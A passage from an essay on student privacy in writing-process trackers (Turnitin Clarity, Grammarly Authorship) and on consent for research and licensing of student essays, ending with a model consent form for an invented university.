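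| Pasting | Each paste, cut and copy, with a search for the source of text from outside | Pasted text, with the name of the website or program if she allows access to her clipboard |
| Timing | Active and inactive time, tab switches, and when she opens or closes the window | Time spent and number of writing sessions |
| AI chats | Her full conversation with Turnitin's assistant, with a summary | Her prompts to generative AI |
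| Who sees it | The instructor, once she submits | Anyone to whom she gives the link |
| How long it lasts | The guides give no period | On her device while she writes, up to 24 hours on Grammarly's servers if she opens the report, and 12 months if she shares it, unless she deletes it sooner |

Clarity lets the instructor play back a student's whole essay, including the sentences she deleted, although it doesn't film students or let anyone watch them live. It also records that a student switched to another tab, but not what she did there.

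If the instructor has turned on the assistant in Turnitin Clarity, he can also read everything students ask it, including any questions they were too embarrassed to ask in office hours. Instructors normally can't read students' chats in ChatGPT Edu.

Turnitin flags an essay if pasted words make up more than half of the final text, or more than 40% of all the words the student added while writing. It also flags fast writing, little revision, and much less writing time than classmates needed. The company presents these flags as reasons to look more closely, not as verdicts, but innocent habits can trigger them. A student who drafts in a plain text editor to avoid AI suggestions, then pastes in the finished essay, would set off both paste flags. Someone who drafts by hand and then types up a clean copy might be flagged for writing too fast.

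Students may have little choice about using Clarity. Louisiana State University of Alexandria has turned it on across its course website, and its *What Is Clarity?* tells instructors that submissions made through the Turnitin tool generate Clarity data automatically. The University of Hong Kong's *Student Writing Assignments in Turnitin Clarity* says that students with a Clarity assignment must work in Clarity's online editor.

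Grammarly Authorship gives students more control. Grammarly promises on its product page, *Authorship*, that a school can't see a report unless the student shares it, though administrators of education accounts see institution-wide totals. But students lose most of that control once an instructor requires the report. St. John's University's *How do I view a student's Grammarly Authorship submission?* says students' submissions should include a report when an assignment uses Authorship.

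The record can also be wrong. Authorship stores its data on one device, so if a student starts on her laptop and continues on a library computer, the report labels her earlier writing "Unknown". An instructor who doesn't know the reason for the label might think she copied that text.

#### Whether the record protects honest students

The main argument for these tools is that AI detectors are worse. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Goldbach used to build plagiarism-detection software and thinks universities should assess how students develop and defend their work. Current detectors may do better than those in the test, but a score still gives an accused student nothing specific to answer. If she can replay four evenings of drafting,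 including the false starts, she has evidence in her favour.

WDIV's *University of Michigan sued by student accused of using AI* (2026) reports that a graduate instructor in a "Great Books" course accused a student, named in the lawsuit only as Jane Doe, of using AI to write her papers. Doe says her tone and style come from anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A full history of her drafts might have cleared her early on, but it might also have shown her instructor in detail how her condition affects the way she works, which is a lot to reveal in response to a suspicion about style.

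A record of a student's typing can't prove that she did her own thinking. She can read a chatbot's essay off her phone and type it in with a few pauses, and the software will record ordinary typing. Honest students therefore give up the privacy of their drafts to a system that careful cheaters may escape. Richards argues that people who feel watched avoid risky ideas. If so, a student who knows that her instructor can replay how she wrote her essay may stop trying out sentences she isn't sure about.

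Students can get most of the protection with fewer drawbacks by keeping the record themselves and showing it only if someone accuses them. If an instructor wants a report, it doesn't have to include everything. Mills argues in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* that students and teachers need this kind of tracking, but the assignment instructions in Mills's *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* have students leave out the replay when they share the report.

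Yeshiva takes a middle position. Its instructors may require software that preserves evidence of the writing process, but students have to hand in their AI chats only during an integrity inquiry, if asked. If an instructor turned on Clarity's assistant, the chats would come with every submission, which would undercut that limit. Yeshiva also accepts a conversation about the work to check who wrote it. Any university that uses trackers should offer students that conversation, and should not treat a refusal to share a record as evidence of cheating.

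### Research and resale

An introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how to ask about research separately. About 900 students take it each semester and submit their code to a program that tests it automatically. According to *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (Niousha, Kang and Norouzi, 2026), students who submitted code first chose whether they wanted feedback from an AI tutor. Those who did could then decide whether to let researchers use their data, and they kept the feedback if they said no.

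A student therefore lost nothing by refusing the research. An ethics board had approved the study before the course introduced the tutor, and the researchers removed names and other identifiers before analysing the data. The companies whose models ran the tutor could not keep the data or train on it. The study used data from 479 students in spring 2024 and 445 in spring 2025, about half of each class. These figures don't show how many students agreed to the research, because the researchers used only some of the assignments and some students may never have wanted the tutor.

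The researchers used the data in ways that might have surprised some of the students who said yes. They trained models to imitate students' successive attempts, including the mistakes. They also had GPT-5 invent the thoughts behind each attempt and guess whether the student felt confused, frustrated or confident. Such models are useful because developers can test AI tutors on simulated students before real ones use them. But the paper describes the second question only as whether students would like their data "to be used for research". A student could reasonably agree to a study of common errors but refuse to help train a model that imitates her, so the question should mention training if the researchers plan it.

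#### The University of Michigan papers

Even signed consent may not cover later uses of the data. On 15 February 2024, Susan Zhang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, posted a LinkedIn message offering her University of Michigan student papers and recordings for training language models. According to Gizmodo's *University of Michigan Says It’s Not Selling Student Data to AI Companies*, the price was $12,595 for 829 papers, or about $15 each, and $25,000 for the papers plus 85 hours of recordings. 404 Media's *University of Michigan Sells Recordings of Study Groups and Office Hours* identified the vendor as Catalyst Research Alliance and at first reported that the university was selling the data.

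The university replied that a new outside vendor had sent the message, that some of the information in it was inaccurate, and that it had asked the vendor to stop. It said no sale had taken place and student data had never been for sale. Volunteers had contributed the material under signed consent in two studies, one from 1997 to 2000 and the other in 2006 and 2007. The data contained no names, and academics had long been able to use it for free.

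New America's *What the University of Michigan Student Data Incident Reveals about Higher Ed* (2024) concluded that critics had wrongly vilified the university, though its relationship with the vendor remained unclear. If the university's account is right, nobody secretly took essays from current students, but the volunteers still may not have agreed to this use of their work. Lindsay Weinberg of Purdue University made the same point in Inside Higher Ed.

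In *Student Data is the New Oil*, Vee describes listening to one of the recordings, which begins with the researchers asking the class for consent. They explained that the recordings were for research and teaching, and that anyone could decline or withdraw. Vee thinks they did nothing wrong, but points out that they didn't mention the web, and that nobody in 1999 would have considered language models. Removing names also protects the speakers less than it once did, because a course title and date can identify the lecturer, and voice recognition might identify the students. New America notes that some of the students talk about their health or relationships.

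Römer (2010), in *Michigan Corpus of Upper-Level Student Papers (MICUSP)*, states that the papers were free for study, research and teaching, but that people who wanted to use them commercially, such as in textbooks or tests, needed permission and might have to pay a fee. Universities can set stricter terms. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *CUP&A Public Research Dataset Releases* allows only non-commercial research and education, and users need written consent before they share a model trained on the data.

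### A form with one question for each use

The form below is for the same invented university as the model notice about ChatGPT Edu. Dr Lee, who does not grade the course, collects the answers.

> **Other uses of essay 2**
>
> These questions are about uses of your essay that the course does not require. You can say yes to some and no to others. A blank counts as no, and you don't need to give a reason. Your answers will not affect your grade, and the person who grades you will not see them.
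>
> 1. **Feedback.** May the teaching assistant, who does not grade this course, put your essay into ChatGPT Edu without your name to help draft comments? If you say no, the assistant will write your comments without AI and return them on the same day. *Yes / No*
> 2. **Writing record.** Would you like to give Dr Lee a Grammarly Authorship report, without the replay, in case someone questions whether you wrote the essay? Dr Lee will open it only if you agree at the time. Grammarly keeps a shared report for 12 months unless you delete it. If you say no, you can show your drafts or discuss the essay instead. *Yes / No*
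> 3. **Research.** May Dr Osei's team read your essay, without your name, to study how students revise? The team will delete it by 31 December 2029. *Yes / No*
> 4. **Training a model.** May the same team use your essay to train a model that imitates student writing? You can change your mind until training starts on 1 September, but the team cannot remove your essay from the model after that. *Yes / No*
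> 5. **Companies.** May the university license your essay to companies, including companies that train AI models? The university would receive the fee and you would not. *Yes / No*

These answers must not affect any grade, and the grader should not see them, so an assistant handles the comments and Dr Lee holds the writing records. An instructor who teaches alone will have to see the answers to question 1, but she can record the grades for essay 2 first and mark later essays without names. If she is also on the research team, Dr Lee should withhold the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 until the course grades are final.

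A university should ask only about uses it has planned. If it doesn't intend to license essays, it can delete question 5 and promise not to license them. Researchers should also leave out essays like the one about the bakery fire unless they can disguise the people in them, because the student can't consent for her father.
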